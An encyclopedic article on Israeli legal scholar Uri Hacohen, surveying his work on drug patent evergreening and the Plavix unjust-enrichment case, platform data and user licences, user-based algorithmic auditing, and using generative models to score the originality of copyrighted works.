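# Uri Hacohen: legal scholar of copyright, data and generative AI

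## Education, academic posts and early work on patents, 2012 to 2023

Uri Y. Hacohen is an Israeli legal scholar at Tel Aviv University who works on intellectual property, data and the regulation of artificial intelligence. His best-known work concerns copyright and generative models, which learn patterns from many works and produce new content such as text or images. With the copyright scholar Niva Elkin-Koren and several computer scientists, he has proposed using these models to measure how original a work is. He has also argued that memorization, in which a model retains training material in a form that lets a user recover some of it, is not the same as copying. He came to these questions through patent law and a dispute over when a drug company should have to give back its profits.

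Hacohen earned his first law degree (LL.B.) at Tel Aviv University in 2012 and a master's (LL.M.) at Columbia Law School in 2014, according to his Tel Aviv law faculty profile, *Dr. Uri Hacohen*. He stayed at Columbia as a visiting scholar in 2014–15. At the University of California, Berkeley, he taught legal studies in 2017 and received a J.S.D., the research doctorate in law, in 2019. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Berkeley's Center of Law, Economics, and Politics, and joined the Tel Aviv law faculty in 2021. He is also a fellow of the faculty's Chief Justice Meir Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation. In 2023–24 he was a member of the Forum for AI and Policy of the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities. Tel Aviv University's research portal lists an unnamed prize dated 12 December 2024.

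The law faculty's profile lists Hacohen as "Lecturer", while two Tel Aviv University pages, *Dr. Uri Hacohen* at the data science centre and *Dr. Uri Y. Hacohen* at the Shamgar Center, list him as "Assistant Professor". The difference is probably a matter of translation, since Israeli universities often use both English titles for the same grade. Promotion does not explain it, because the "Assistant Professor" pages appear to be older; they list as forthcoming some articles that the "Lecturer" page lists as published. None of the three pages is recent enough to establish his rank in 2026.

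### What patents and copyright protect

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the application. The inventor has to apply, and a patent office checks that the invention is new and not obvious. In return, the inventor discloses to the public how the invention works. Copyright covers works such as books, pictures, music and software. It arises without an application and lasts much longer, but it only stops copying, so unlike a patent, it can't be infringed by someone who arrives at the same work independently.

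Copyright protects only original expression, the part of a work that comes from its author and shows some creativity. It does not protect ideas, facts or methods. Anyone may write a play about lovers from feuding families, but may not copy another living playwright's dialogue, and courts decide where protection begins between those extremes case by case. To find infringement, a US court requires proof of copying and of substantial similarity, which means sufficient likeness to the work's protected expression. The defendant may still rely on fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed uses. The court then weighs four statutory factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market.

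### Drug patents and unjust enrichment

Unjust enrichment is the branch of private law that makes people hand over gains they have no right to keep. In intellectual property, the defendant is usually an infringer who has profited from somebody else's right. Hacohen's doctorate, *Unjust Enrichment of Intellectual Property Right-Holders*, instead concerns owners who have gained too much. He applied this idea to the drug industry in three articles: "Evergreening at Risk" (2020), "Autumn is Coming" (2022), and a Hebrew article in the law journal *Mishpatim*, "הגנה על תחרות פרמצבטית באמצעות דיני עשיית עושר ולא במשפט" (2023), whose title means roughly "Protecting pharmaceutical competition through the law of unjust enrichment".

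Evergreening means extending a drug's market exclusivity through further patents on minor changes to it. When the basic patent lapses, any manufacturer may copy the drug, and prices can collapse. Hacohen gives the example of simvastatin, whose monthly cost fell from $150 to $7 within months of generic entry. A later patent on a new salt or crystal form often keeps cheap copies of the old version off the market. The patent covers only the change, so patients who see no value in the change should be able to buy those copies, but rivals cannot tell whether they will infringe the patent, and courts take years to decide. Each day of delay is worth a great deal to the brand company. AbbVie's anti-inflammatory drug Humira brought in more than $13.6 billion in 2016, close to $40 million a day.

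The case Hacohen treats most fully is that of Plavix, a drug against heart attacks and strokes with revenues of $8.6 billion in 2009. Its maker, Sanofi, held a basic Israeli patent that ran until February 2008. In November 2000 Sanofi applied for a second, on a new crystal form of the same compound that had turned up during production at one of its plants. The new form was more stable than the old, and a trace of it could make the old form convert spontaneously. A rival might therefore set out to make the free version, end up with some of the new one, and face a lawsuit if the patent office granted the application. Teva, the large Israeli generic manufacturer, had regulatory approval in 2007 but stayed out until May 2009, fifteen months after the basic patent expired. A second generic company, Unipharm, entered as soon as its own approval came through. Sanofi dropped the application in June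 2010, so the patent that rivals had feared never existed. (The trial court had no direct proof that fear of conversion held Teva back; it inferred this from circumstantial evidence.)

Hacohen reproduces an example from the trial court's judgment to show how a patent application alone can keep a generic firm out of the market. The brand company earns a monopoly profit of 100. If a generic firm enters, total profit falls to 20 and the two firms split it equally. Entry costs the generic firm 5, leaving it a net gain of 5. But if it loses a patent suit, it may have to compensate the brand company for the 90 in profit it lost. A 6 per cent chance that the patent will hold is therefore enough to deter entry, because the expected loss of 5.4 exceeds the gain of 5.

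On the same figures, ordinary damages would not remedy the harm. The generic firm that stayed out of the market lost 5 and the brand company gained 90, so after compensating that rival in full, the brand company is still 85 ahead, mostly at the expense of patients, health funds and the state. American antitrust law triples damages, but a 2013 bill to introduce punitive damages into Israeli competition law failed. Consumers can bring class actions, but they rarely know what happened during a patent application, and in the Plavix affair they sued only after the generic company had.

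Patent law has its own penalties for misleading the patent office. Hacohen considers the fine trivial and the main penalty, loss of the patent, poorly targeted. A company that hid information that would have led the office to refuse the patent loses only what it could not have obtained honestly, while one that hid something trivial loses an otherwise valid patent. He thinks stricter examination of later drug patents, which India adopted in 2005, would help. Some patents would still survive it and leave rivals unsure what they cover.

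Unipharm instead asked for Sanofi's profits. It sued for 2.6 million shekels, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Background*. On 8 October 2015 Judge Ofer Grosskopf of the district court ordered Sanofi to provide accounts, as the law firm S. Horowitz reported in *Game changer in the pharmaceutical industry*. Grosskopf had developed the theory behind the claim as an academic. In a typical unjust enrichment suit, the defendant has taken something that belonged to the claimant, but Grosskopf's theory covers market rivals, neither of whom owns the disputed profits. Under his theory, a competitor who breaks the rules of competition must give up the gain to deter others, and the claimant acts more as an enforcer than as a victim.

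The Supreme Court upheld the claim in July 2021. It held that Sanofi had intentionally deceived the patent office and withheld material information, as the law firm Arnon set out in *Competition Law aspects of patent Licensing & Enforcement in Israel* (2022). In December 2023 the court reaffirmed the ruling, according to S. Horowitz's *The revolution in the Israeli Patent Law was confirmed, once again*.

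Hacohen's proposed remedy changed over the three articles. In 2020 he wanted brand companies to return their extra profits whenever later patents that had prolonged a monopoly turned out to be invalid, even without proof of deceit. In *Autumn is Coming* he applied the Israeli ruling to the United States, where he thought its logic was even stronger and federal courts could adopt much of it without new legislation. He also proposed tripling the amount returned, by analogy with American antitrust damages. By 2023 he proposed two tiers. For careless deception, the company would return only what it earned beyond what honest competition would have brought, which is 90 in the example above. For deliberate deception, it would return the full 100, and other victims could also sue.

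Who should collect the award is a harder question. In the Supreme Court, Justice George Karra, dissenting on this point, wanted Unipharm to prove that Sanofi's deception had misled Unipharm itself. The majority accepted a looser link between the deception and the harm. Hacohen thinks that even the looser link rewards the wrong conduct. A generic firm that launches at once despite the risk brings prices down and may even profit from having few rivals, so it can show no loss and has no claim, while a firm that waits keeps its claim. He would instead let only firms that launched at risk sue, and in the lower tier he would give the whole award to the first of them. If several firms shared it, they would have reason to delay the suit together while the sum grew, and the brand company could more easily buy one of them off.

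He admits that this looks unjust at first sight, and that dropping causation altogether conflicts with basic principles of private law. Without causation, there would be no obvious reason to reject a claim to the profits from a Sanofi employee who exposed the scheme. Requiring a launch at risk excludes such claims, but it does not explain why a firm that lost nothing deserves the money, which only deterrence can justify.

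The most serious objection to the scheme is that it could deter too much. A company that fears losing its profits may keep an improvement secret instead of patenting it. It may also send the patent office an excessive number of documents so that nobody can accuse it of hiding one, a danger that Israel's Attorney General raised in the Plavix case. The Supreme Court responded by limiting liability to knowing deception. Hacohen would instead limit the claim mainly to monopolists by basing it on competition law, because a later patent does little harm where a drug already has competitors. The claimant would normally have to prove bad faith and show that the patent never had a realistic chance. The burden would shift to the company only after proof that it had concealed information relevant to the grant. He adds that brand companies should bear the uncertainty that generic firms bear now, because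 they know better than anyone what their later patents are worth.

That reply works better for the 2023 scheme than for the 2020 one, because a company can choose not to deceive the patent office but cannot be sure that a court will uphold a patent it sought in good faith. However, the 2023 scheme is narrower, and under it a company keeps the money from an honest application for a doubtful patent, even though that application can delay generic drugs just as long as a deceptive one.

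Other critics deny that evergreening is a problem. The Cato Institute's *Evergreening Myth* argues that later drug patents cover separate inventions that each meet the legal standard, so nothing is "extended". Hacohen accepts part of this. He rejects the American scholar Robin Feldman's proposal to allow one patent per drug, because some later patents cover real improvements. But the Plavix record is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing is extended, since companies could legally copy the old crystal form from February 2008 and no copy reached Israeli patients for fifteen months. A single case cannot show how common such delays are, and the critics' argument is stronger on this point. *The Evergreening Metaphor in Intellectual Property Scholarship* argues that scholars have yet to produce the careful empirical work that major reform would need.

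### Patents and economic growth

In the same year as "Evergreening at Risk", Hacohen and the Berkeley law-and-economics scholar Robert Cooter published a defence of strong patents, *Progress in the Useful Arts* (Cooter and Hacohen, 2020). The US Constitution lets Congress grant patents to promote progress, which Cooter and Hacohen read as growth through innovation. They therefore argue that lawyers should judge patents by their effect on growth and worry less about efficiency, meaning the best use of existing goods and techniques. *The Macroeconomics Of Intellectual Property* (2023) places the article in an emerging line of scholarship, led by Cooter, that ranks growth above everything else.

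Their first principle, separation, is that patents should be strong against consumers and producers and weak against people who experiment with an invention or improve on it. A patent raises an invention's price. If the buyer consumes the invention or manufactures with it, the higher price moves money from a static activity to an innovator, which makes innovating more profitable. If the buyer is also an innovator, the money only passes from one innovator to another, and some is lost in the transfer.

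The second principle, overtaking, is that compounding growth can make up for the welfare lost to high prices now. For example, an economy that starts 10 per cent poorer but grows two percentage points a year faster catches up in under six years. When the gains arrive that quickly, Cooter and Hacohen see no need to balance them against the losses. This depends on patents raising the growth rate itself, and by a large amount. If stronger protection produces only a single batch of extra inventions, the loss may never be made up.

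This is in tension with the evergreening articles. The separation principle favours strong patents against producers, including generic manufacturers, and Cooter and Hacohen criticise the anti-evergreening bills then before Congress. They write that high consumer prices do not justify patent reform "in the absence of aggravating circumstances". Deceiving a patent office is plausibly such a circumstance, so the 2023 scheme can be consistent with the growth theory. The 2020 proposal required no deceit, so it is consistent with the theory only if one also accepts that an invalid patent costs patients money without producing any innovation.

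Hacohen argues that in a well-run system, a later drug patent would stop rivals from copying the small new element but leave the old drug free to copy. On this view, an exclusive right should reach only as far as its owner's contribution. This principle also links his patent work to his later writing. His work with Elkin-Koren on measuring originality applies a similar test to copyright, which protects only what an author has added. Before that, he turned to the data that users supply to online platforms, where it is much harder to say who contributed what.

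## Users' data, platform competition and the auditing of algorithms, 2022 to 2024

Social media users supply the platforms with creative work and records of their own behaviour. Hacohen began with the creative work in *A Penny for Their Creations* (2022), written with Amit Elazari and Talia Schwartz-Maor.

### What users give away when they post

A photographer who posts a picture usually keeps the copyright but grants the platform a licence to use the work. The platform needs permission to copy the picture in order to store and display it, but most licences go much further and let the platform alter the picture, sell it and make new works from it. Nearly all last for ever, even if the user deletes the account, and let the platform pass its rights on to other companies. Some also require users to give up any claim to credit for their work or to payment for ideas they submit. The photographer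 can still sell the picture elsewhere, but cannot promise a buyer exclusive use, because the platform may license it too.

To find out what these rights mean to users, the authors carried out a large study of the licences and of users' attitudes to them. They asked whether users know how much they grant, whether they would understand the terms if they read them, and whether those who knew more would share less or leave. The last question concerns the "salience" of a term, meaning how far it affects people's decisions. Competition can restrain only the terms that customers take into account. A platform that shows too many advertisements may lose users, but it will not lose them over an overly broad licence if nobody thinks about the licence. The case for regulating a term is therefore stronger when the term is not salient.

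Earlier research suggests that few users know the terms. Fiesler (2015), in *Reality and Perception of Copyright Terms of Service for Online Content Creation*, reported that the terms of 30 sites averaged 3,852 words and required the reading level of a second-year university student. Reading all 30 would take almost eight hours. Fiesler's team also surveyed more than 400 people. Fewer than half expected a social media site to claim the right to pass their work to third parties, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow. This survey weakens the claim in *A Penny for Their Creations* to be the first "comprehensive", "large-sample" study of the subject, unless those terms are read strictly.

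People who are surprised by a term may not act on it. Fiesler (2016) describes users who vowed, in comments on news articles, to stop posting after controversies over platforms' terms, but such vows are easy to make. Users who stay do not necessarily accept the licence either, because leaving a platform can mean leaving friends or an audience behind. The salience test therefore works best where users have another platform to move to. In two 2023 articles on records of users' behaviour, Hacohen examined how much choice the market is likely to leave them.

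### How user data strengthens a platform

In an ordinary network effect, people join a service, such as a telephone network, because others are on it. In a data network effect, a company uses records of what its users do to improve its service, which attracts more users, who generate more records. In *User-Generated Data Network Effects and Market Competition Dynamics* (2023), Hacohen divides these improvements into optimisation of the service, personalisation for each user and continuous diversification into new services.

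A search engine illustrates all of these. When many people type a misspelt name and then correct it, the engine can offer the correction to the next person. One user's past searches can indicate whether "jaguar" means the car or the animal. And if millions of people search for flights, the company learns that it could sell a travel service, and to whom.

The gains from more data eventually shrink. Once thousands of people have corrected the same misspelling, another correction adds almost nothing, and a smaller rival with a few thousand examples may do just as well. More data still helps with rare searches, because even a very large search engine may have received each one only a handful of times. A lead in data therefore protects a company best where users' needs are varied or change quickly, and where rivals cannot buy or collect comparable data.

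Newcomers also face a different problem than they would in an ordinary network. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, in Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021), use the example of video game consoles. Buyers want the console that will attract the most good games and the most friends, so they try to guess what others will choose, and they usually expect it to be the established firm's console. Someone choosing a search engine has less need to guess, because they can judge it by today's results. An entrant with a better product has a chance if it can survive long enough to collect the data it lacks.

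Hacohen concludes that competition in these markets is unstable and tends to produce dominant conglomerates that span several industries. He considers this process "natural and efficient", and therefore good for welfare. But he also warns that the same data helps a company to detect and neutralise emerging rivals, charge different users different prices and manipulate their behaviour.

Economists disagree about both halves of this account. Prüfer and Schottmüller modelled two firms that repeatedly decide how much to invest in innovation, in a market where data about users makes quality cheaper to produce. In their model, the market tips towards monopoly under very mild conditions. Neither the dominant firm nor its competitors then have much reason to innovate, because the competitors know the leader can match any improvement more cheaply. If that is right, the efficiencies Hacohen describes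 may fade once one company dominates the market.

Evans and Schmalensee, in *Network Effects*, say that the idea of an insurmountable advantage from data has no theoretical or empirical support, and that numerous counterexamples disprove it. Their claim about theory goes too far, because Prüfer and Schottmüller's model provides some support. The counterexamples do show that tipping is not inevitable. Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, added the example of start-ups that took an early lead in generative AI, although Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Amazon held far more data about users. This is good evidence that having a lot of data in one market does not guarantee success in the next. It is weaker evidence about services such as search, because the early generative models learned mostly from published text and needed few records of users' behaviour.

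*The Platform Property Paradox* (2026) makes a more recent criticism of the word "natural", tracing platforms' dominance to the design of property rights. Contracts, intellectual property, trade secrets and data protection law let a platform enclose its network and keep the benefits that users create for one another. Hacohen's own work on auditing supports this view. He describes platforms that use restrictive terms to stop outsiders from collecting data and take action against attempts to reverse-engineer their algorithms. If a company's lead depends partly on such barriers, the law could reduce that lead without making the product worse.

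### Regulation instead of break-ups

Hacohen calls proposals to break up the large technology companies "ill-advised". His objection follows from his view that a company's services can improve by learning from one another's users, since separating them would lose some of that improvement. He would rather policymakers learn from the regulation of older network industries. In *Policy Implications of User-Generated Data Network Effects* (2023), he examines several options, including a modernised form of public utility regulation, open access, and adjusted standards for monopolisation and mergers. He most clearly prefers utility-style regulation and open access.

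Public utility regulation leaves a dominant company whole but restricts how it may use its position, for instance by requiring it to serve everyone on fair terms. Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2020), in *Regulating Multisided Platforms*, caution against emphasizing the utility-like side of platforms. The European Union has nevertheless moved toward utility regulation. De Streel (2026) finds that its Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act share several core features of such regulation, although legislators did not think of them that way. Hacohen's preference was therefore less radical than it might sound to an American reader, but the resemblance is not evidence that such rules work.

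Open access would let other companies use data the dominant company has collected. Van Alstyne, an information systems scholar at Boston University, argues that current proposals fail because they give an entity its own data without the context that makes it useful. For example, a shopper who takes a purchase history to a rival site leaves behind the histories of similar shoppers, which made the recommendations good. Van Alstyne proposes an "in-situ" right that would let users allow a third party to work with their data where it is already stored.

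Cong and Mayer argue in *Antitrust Regulation and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms* that users who share data do not consider how it affects the service for others or the concentration of the market, so platforms may collect too much or too little. In their model, data sharing, privacy protection and markets for data cannot fully correct this, and they propose a union through which users would act together. A photographer deciding whether to accept a licence faces a similar problem, since one person's refusal changes almost nothing.

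Merger control usually concentrates on companies that compete, or might soon compete, with each other. Hacohen's analysis gives regulators a reason to look further, because data from one market can create power in a seemingly unrelated one. According to ICLE, the research centre that also published Manne and Auer's article, several authorities have already used such reasoning to stop large platforms from buying smaller firms in adjacent markets. ICLE thinks enforcers should examine the assumption before they act on it. Because the evidence on tipping is disputed, an authority should at least have to show that rivals would find the particular data hard to match.

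### Audits by users

These policies cannot work well if nobody outside a platform knows what its algorithms do. Hacohen calls auditing an "unrecognized prerequisite" for giving users more control over data, because users cannot bargain over harms they don't know about. He posted a draft of *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* in August 2023, and *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* published the final article in 2025 in an issue on AI, competition and markets.

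An algorithmic audit looks for social harm, such as racial bias or manipulation, in a system whose workings the public cannot see. Platforms are best able to audit themselves because they have the expertise and can monitor their own data continuously, but they have the least reason to because they have profits to protect. Academics and regulators are more willing but know much less about the systems. Hired auditors get better access than these outsiders but lose some independence. When auditors examined Pymetrics, a company whose games screen job applicants, they tested for racial and gender bias but not for whether doing well in the games predicts doing well in the job.

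The Digital Services Act gives approved independent researchers access to platforms' data. Hacohen thinks this is insufficient because the platforms still control what they hand over. Users can supply further evidence, since they know much of what they gave the algorithm and can see what it gave back. Enough users together can reconstruct data that a platform keeps secret. An auditor could then compare the platform's official policy on removing content with the posts that users actually lost.

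Users also come across harms that appear only in everyday use, which *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) had identified as a blind spot of formal audits. Twitter tested its image-cropping tool before launch and found no problem, but users then discovered that it was biased against Black people. In a study by Alicia DeVos, Aditi Dhabalia, Shen, Holstein and Eslami, users who looked for biases in Google's image search found more than 150, according to Hacohen. But users are much less able to notice problems in an algorithm that works out of sight, such as one that rejects loan applications.

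Hacohen classifies these audits by who runs them and by whether they start from a hypothesis. Researchers who have a hypothesis can recruit users to test it. In one study of Google, 187 people installed a browser extension that ran set searches, and the researchers found little evidence that personalisation made the results more partisan. Most participants were white men, so the sample did not represent the public well. Researchers without a hypothesis can instead build an archive and search it for anything suspicious. The Israeli scholar Anat Ben-David did this for political advertising on Facebook by collecting screenshots from anonymous users and turning them into searchable text.

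Users can rarely prove much by running an audit alone. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and saw advertisements for arrest records. To test whether race was a factor, she had to search for many names common among Black Americans and compare the results statistically with those for other names. Most users lack the skills to do that. Open-ended audits run by users are even harder. Hacohen considers them nearly impossible at present, because an archive is of little use until many people have contributed and early contributors gain little.

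The law adds to these difficulties. Facebook's terms forbid people to collect data by automated means without permission, to open accounts solely for research, or to help others do either. Meta, its owner, blocked several projects for allegedly breaking its rules, including one in which 1,500 volunteers helped the group AlgorithmWatch study Instagram. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises "unauthorized" access to a computer, and courts have not settled what that means online. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) a federal court ruled that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites for research was not a crime, but a platform may still sue for breach of contract. European data protection law also creates a risk when a volunteer's screen shows other people's information, although it has an exemption for research. Even a successful audit may carry little weight, since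 *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) found the legal value of such audits uncertain.

Hacohen's main legal proposal is a safe harbour, a statute that would protect researchers from liability for audits they conduct with users' help. He adopts the idea from the Knight Institute at Columbia University and wants to combine it with duties on platforms to share data, so that the data from users and from platforms can be checked against each other. The safe harbour is the best supported of his proposals, because platforms have used their terms of service to stop such research.

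For users who lack skills or motivation, he suggests public forums with expert guidance, and rewards modelled on those for whistleblowers. A user would report a suspected harm with some initial evidence and receive a bounty if the regulator opened an investigation. Vice's *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms* had made a similar suggestion. Paying users before anyone has confirmed the harm could attract weak complaints. Software such as IndieLabel, presented in *End-User Audits*, may also help. It takes one user's judgements on a small number of examples and predicts how that user would judge thousands more. The predictions rely on the audited system's training data, so an outsider would first have to obtain that data.

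Hacohen proposes supporting large archives through public funding and "auditing trusts", which would pool users' data for research. Governments could appoint these trusts and legally require them to act in users' interests, or users could set them up themselves. He would allow governments to encourage or even oblige users to share data with the appointed trusts, at least where sharing would affect only the privacy of commercial third parties such as advertisers. He also suggests that platforms might have to provide the technical connections. This would make data collection much cheaper, but it would return some control over the evidence to platforms, and auditors would still need screenshots or browser extensions to check the data they received.

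He describes user-based audits as impartial because they are independent of the platforms. This has the same problem, because users have interests too. The YouTubers who suspected the site of withholding advertising from videos on LGBTQ subjects had income at stake, which gave them good reason to investigate but also meant that someone else needed to check their findings.

Official demand for audits may not help researchers much either. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied the audit market growing around the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and they warn that traditional auditors could crowd out ambitious research through standardised methods, layers of subcontracting and tight deadlines. A safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits but would not give them a place in that market.

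## Using generative models to measure originality, 2023 to 2024

After studying what users contribute to platforms, Hacohen turned to the originality of creative works. He worked with colleagues at Tel Aviv University's Algorithmic Governance Lab. Niva Elkin-Koren, who co-directs the lab, developed the legal theory with him. Amit Bermano, Adi Haviv and Shahar Sarfaty from computer science and Roi Livni from electrical engineering worked on the technical side. In 2024 the group released a law review article and two technical papers, which propose that a generative model can help courts judge how original a work is.

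### Why common expressions lose protection

Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2024) base the legal theory in *Copyright Regenerated* on a pattern they find across copyright law, which they call the genericity principle. The more widely an expression has spread through existing works, the less the law protects it. Genericity is therefore the opposite of originality, and it can grow after a work appears. In 1867 the playwright Augustin Daly staged a scene with a character tied to a railway track. When Dion Boucicault used a similar scene a year later, Daly sued and won. A court today would probably treat the scene as a stock element that anyone may use.

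In a 1997 case, a court accepted that a company selling class rings had copied the line "You've got to stand for something" from a song by Aaron Tippin. It still found no infringement, because sermons, political speeches and newspaper articles used the phrase without any connection to the song.

The justification is economic, since exclusive rights encourage authors to create but also restrict later authors, and the restriction does more harm once an expression has become part of a shared language. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court let Google reuse parts of the Java programming language, partly because so many programmers had already learned them.

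The principle applies regardless of how an expression became common, whether through licences that made its author rich or through infringement that its author could not stop. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren leave open whether the law should ignore this difference. They acknowledge that owners who fear losing protection might enforce their rights too aggressively.

### Thin and thick protection

US courts already try to separate original expression from the rest of a work. The most developed method comes from a 1992 software case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*. Under it, a court breaks the work down into levels, from its general purpose to its details, and filters out what copyright does not protect, such as ideas and stock elements. It then compares what remains with the defendant's work.

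The degree of similarity a copyright owner must prove can depend on how original the work is. A work with little original expression gets thin protection, which stops only near-identical copying, while a highly expressive work gets thick protection, which also covers looser imitation. Apple lost its case over the look of Microsoft's Windows because Apple's interface contained so much unoriginal material that only a virtually identical one would have infringed.

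Hacohen and Elkin-Koren object that courts usually treat each element as either protected or unprotected, and then pay little attention to how original the protected elements are. They propose a sliding scale, on which the owner has to prove less similarity when the originality score is higher. Some courts do not accept that the standard should vary, so the proposal would change the law in places as well as measure what already matters in copyright law.

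### The bias that makes a score possible

Generative models reproduce common patterns more readily than rare ones. Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing random noise in small steps. They trained it on 10,000 images, each showing either 2 or 10 circles on a white background, and then generated 1,000 new images. Some showed numbers of circles absent from the training images, but the output still leaned towards 2 and 10.

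The researchers also masked the apple that covers the man's face in René Magritte's *The Son of Man* and had Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, fill the gap. It produced men's faces, and mostly still did when they added the painter's name and the title to the prompt. The model replaced Magritte's unusual choice, the apple, with the face that would normally appear there.

For text, they gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, idioms with the last word missing. After "put words in someone's", the model assigned "mouth" a probability of 0.74. After "play it by", its top prediction was "yourself", at 0.37, instead of the correct word, "ear".

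### Turning a picture into made-up words

The group scores a picture using textual inversion, which Rinon Gal and colleagues had developed so that people could add their own subjects to an image generator. A generator like Stable Diffusion converts each token of a prompt, such as a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers that guides the removal of noise. Textual inversion starts with a picture and finds a token that will produce it.

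The procedure creates a new token that starts with the numbers of an ordinary word, such as "house". It adds noise to the target picture, runs the model with the new token as a guide, and measures how badly the model removes the noise. It then adjusts the token's numbers slightly to reduce the error, leaving the rest of the model fixed, and repeats the process. The group's experiments used 2,000 rounds. The resulting pseudo-word means nothing to a person but makes the generator draw something close to the target. If one pseudo-word is not enough, the researchers can train a sequence of several.

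Because the model stays fixed, the tokens must supply whatever it would not produce by itself. A picture made of familiar patterns should therefore need fewer tokens than an original one. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren compare this to the way most people can picture a cat as soon as they hear the word but need more help to picture an armadillo.

Their first test used six images and one pseudo-word for each. A single pseudo-word was enough to reproduce a portrait of Barack Obama and Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and to make variations such as Obama in sunglasses. It captured only some features of two rarer images, a portrait and a floating robot, and did worse on two images absent from the training data. These results fit the theory, but in this test they did not check whether longer sequences of pseudo-words would capture the other four images.

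### Counting the tokens

Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues (2024), in *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, filled this gap by training sequences of one to five tokens. They began with 100,000 artificial images of coloured shapes, so that they knew how common each combination was. A circle and a square appeared together in 30 per cent of the images, a circle and a triangle in 0.1 per cent, and a square and a triangle in none. They tested 20 images of each kind. Most of the common images needed one token to reproduce, the rare ones typically two or three, and the unseen ones generally four or five. A few could not be reproduced even with five. The researchers checked that the shapes changed position between outputs, which suggested that the tokens had captured the combination of shapes rather than simply storing the picture.

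They went on to test Stable Diffusion 1.4 on real images that a human expert had labelled common or original. The original ones included new work by the illustrator Daniel Goldfarb. For each image they generated 20 reconstructions and averaged their distance from the target, using a measure called DreamSim that its developers had tuned to human judgements of similarity. A lower number means a closer match. The published examples show a clear difference with one token:

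| Subject | Common image, 1 token | Original image, 1 token | Original image, 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Art | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Sport photography | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Animals | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Adding tokens did not always reduce the distance, however. For the original sports photograph, it worsened from 0.36 with two tokens to 0.56 with four. The number of tokens required for a picture therefore depends on the researcher's cut-off, and small changes in the cut-off could change the count a lot. For real pictures, the distance after a single token looks like a steadier score than the token count.

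The experiment with shapes also defines originality as rarity, so it shows that token counts track rarity, but not that rarity is what copyright law means by originality. The real images come closer to testing the legal meaning, but their labels came from an expert, not from court decisions. A stronger test would score works from decided cases and compare the scores with the protection judges gave them. Haviv and colleagues acknowledge that textual inversion may miss some aspects of originality in complex images, that the results depend on the quality and diversity of the training data, and that the correlation may not hold for other kinds of model.

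### Warhol's portraits of Prince

Hacohen and Elkin-Koren illustrate the use of scores with *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. Andy Warhol based a series of sixteen works on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, and the Andy Warhol Foundation later licensed one of them. A trial court found fair use, but an appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court sided with Goldsmith over a strong dissent. The dispute was partly about how much Warhol had to add for his work to count as "transformative", a consideration under the first fair use factor.

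Hacohen and Elkin-Koren expect that Goldsmith's photograph would have scored fairly low because photographs largely record facts, the conventions of portraiture limit the photographer's choices, and many other people had photographed Prince. They think Warhol's version would also score low today because so many artists have adopted his style, but might have scored higher when the Foundation licensed it. If it had scored much higher than the photograph, the Court might have been more inclined to weigh the first two fair use factors in Warhol's favour.

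They would score a work's originality as of the date of the alleged infringement, because an expression can become generic after its creation. Someone who copies a scene after it has become stock takes less from its author than someone who copied it when it was new. Fixing the date also stops a defendant from relying on imitations made after the alleged infringement.

The dates do not support the Warhol example. Warhol made the series in 1984, but the licence before the Supreme Court dated from 2016, when his style had been familiar for decades, so his score in 2016 would probably have been close to his score now. Scoring past infringements is also difficult in practice, because it would require a model trained only on works that existed at the time.

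### Litigation, registration and licensing

Courts could use scores to set the required degree of similarity, inform the fair use analysis and help estimate the licence fee an owner had lost. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren do not want a score to decide a case. They reject "technological solutionism", the belief that technology alone can solve human problems, and leave the trade-offs to courts and other public institutions. In *Warhol*, the Court would still have had to consider the commercial purpose of the licence, how much Warhol took and the effect on Goldsmith's market.

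The US Copyright Office could use originality scores when it decides whether to register works made with AI. It refused to register images that Kris Kashtanova had made for a comic book with the image generator Midjourney, because it found that Midjourney, not Kashtanova, had originated them. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren suggest that the Office could instead compare such images with what the model had already learned and register those that score highly. But a high score would show only that an image is unusual, and a generator can produce an unusual image from a dull prompt. The score would therefore not answer the Office's objection, which was about who the author was.

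In licensing, owners could advertise high scores, and AI developers could look for works that would teach their models something new. This is the least demanding use of the scores, because a score from a developer's own model measures fairly directly how unfamiliar a work is to that model, whether or not a court would call the work original.

### When familiar does not mean generic

*Starry Night* may need only one token because many artists paint in a similar way, or because the training data contains many copies of it. Only the first explanation would show that other people had come to share its expression. If copies alone could lower a score, a work would lose protection for being popular. This makes no difference to *Starry Night*, whose copyright expired long ago, but it would matter a great deal to the owner of a recent film poster's copyright.

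Hacohen and colleagues reply that developers might have to remove duplicates and pirated copies from their training data, make the data comprehensive and update it regularly. *Copyright Regenerated* similarly assumes that the data is "natural", meaning that it reflects how people really use expressions. Removing exact copies would help, but it would leave parodies, merchandise and photographs of the work on a wall. Some of these are evidence that an expression has entered the culture, but others show only that its owner sells many licences. The group tested Stable Diffusion as released, so it did not measure the effect of cleaner data on the scores.

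A token count also does not separate facts from expression. Stable Diffusion may have reproduced the Obama portrait easily because Obama's face is familiar, but the photographer did not create his face. A passport photograph of an unknown person could need several tokens although it contains hardly any creative choices. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren accept that copyright never protects facts, however rare. A court would therefore still have to filter out the facts first, which is part of the work the score was supposed to make easier.

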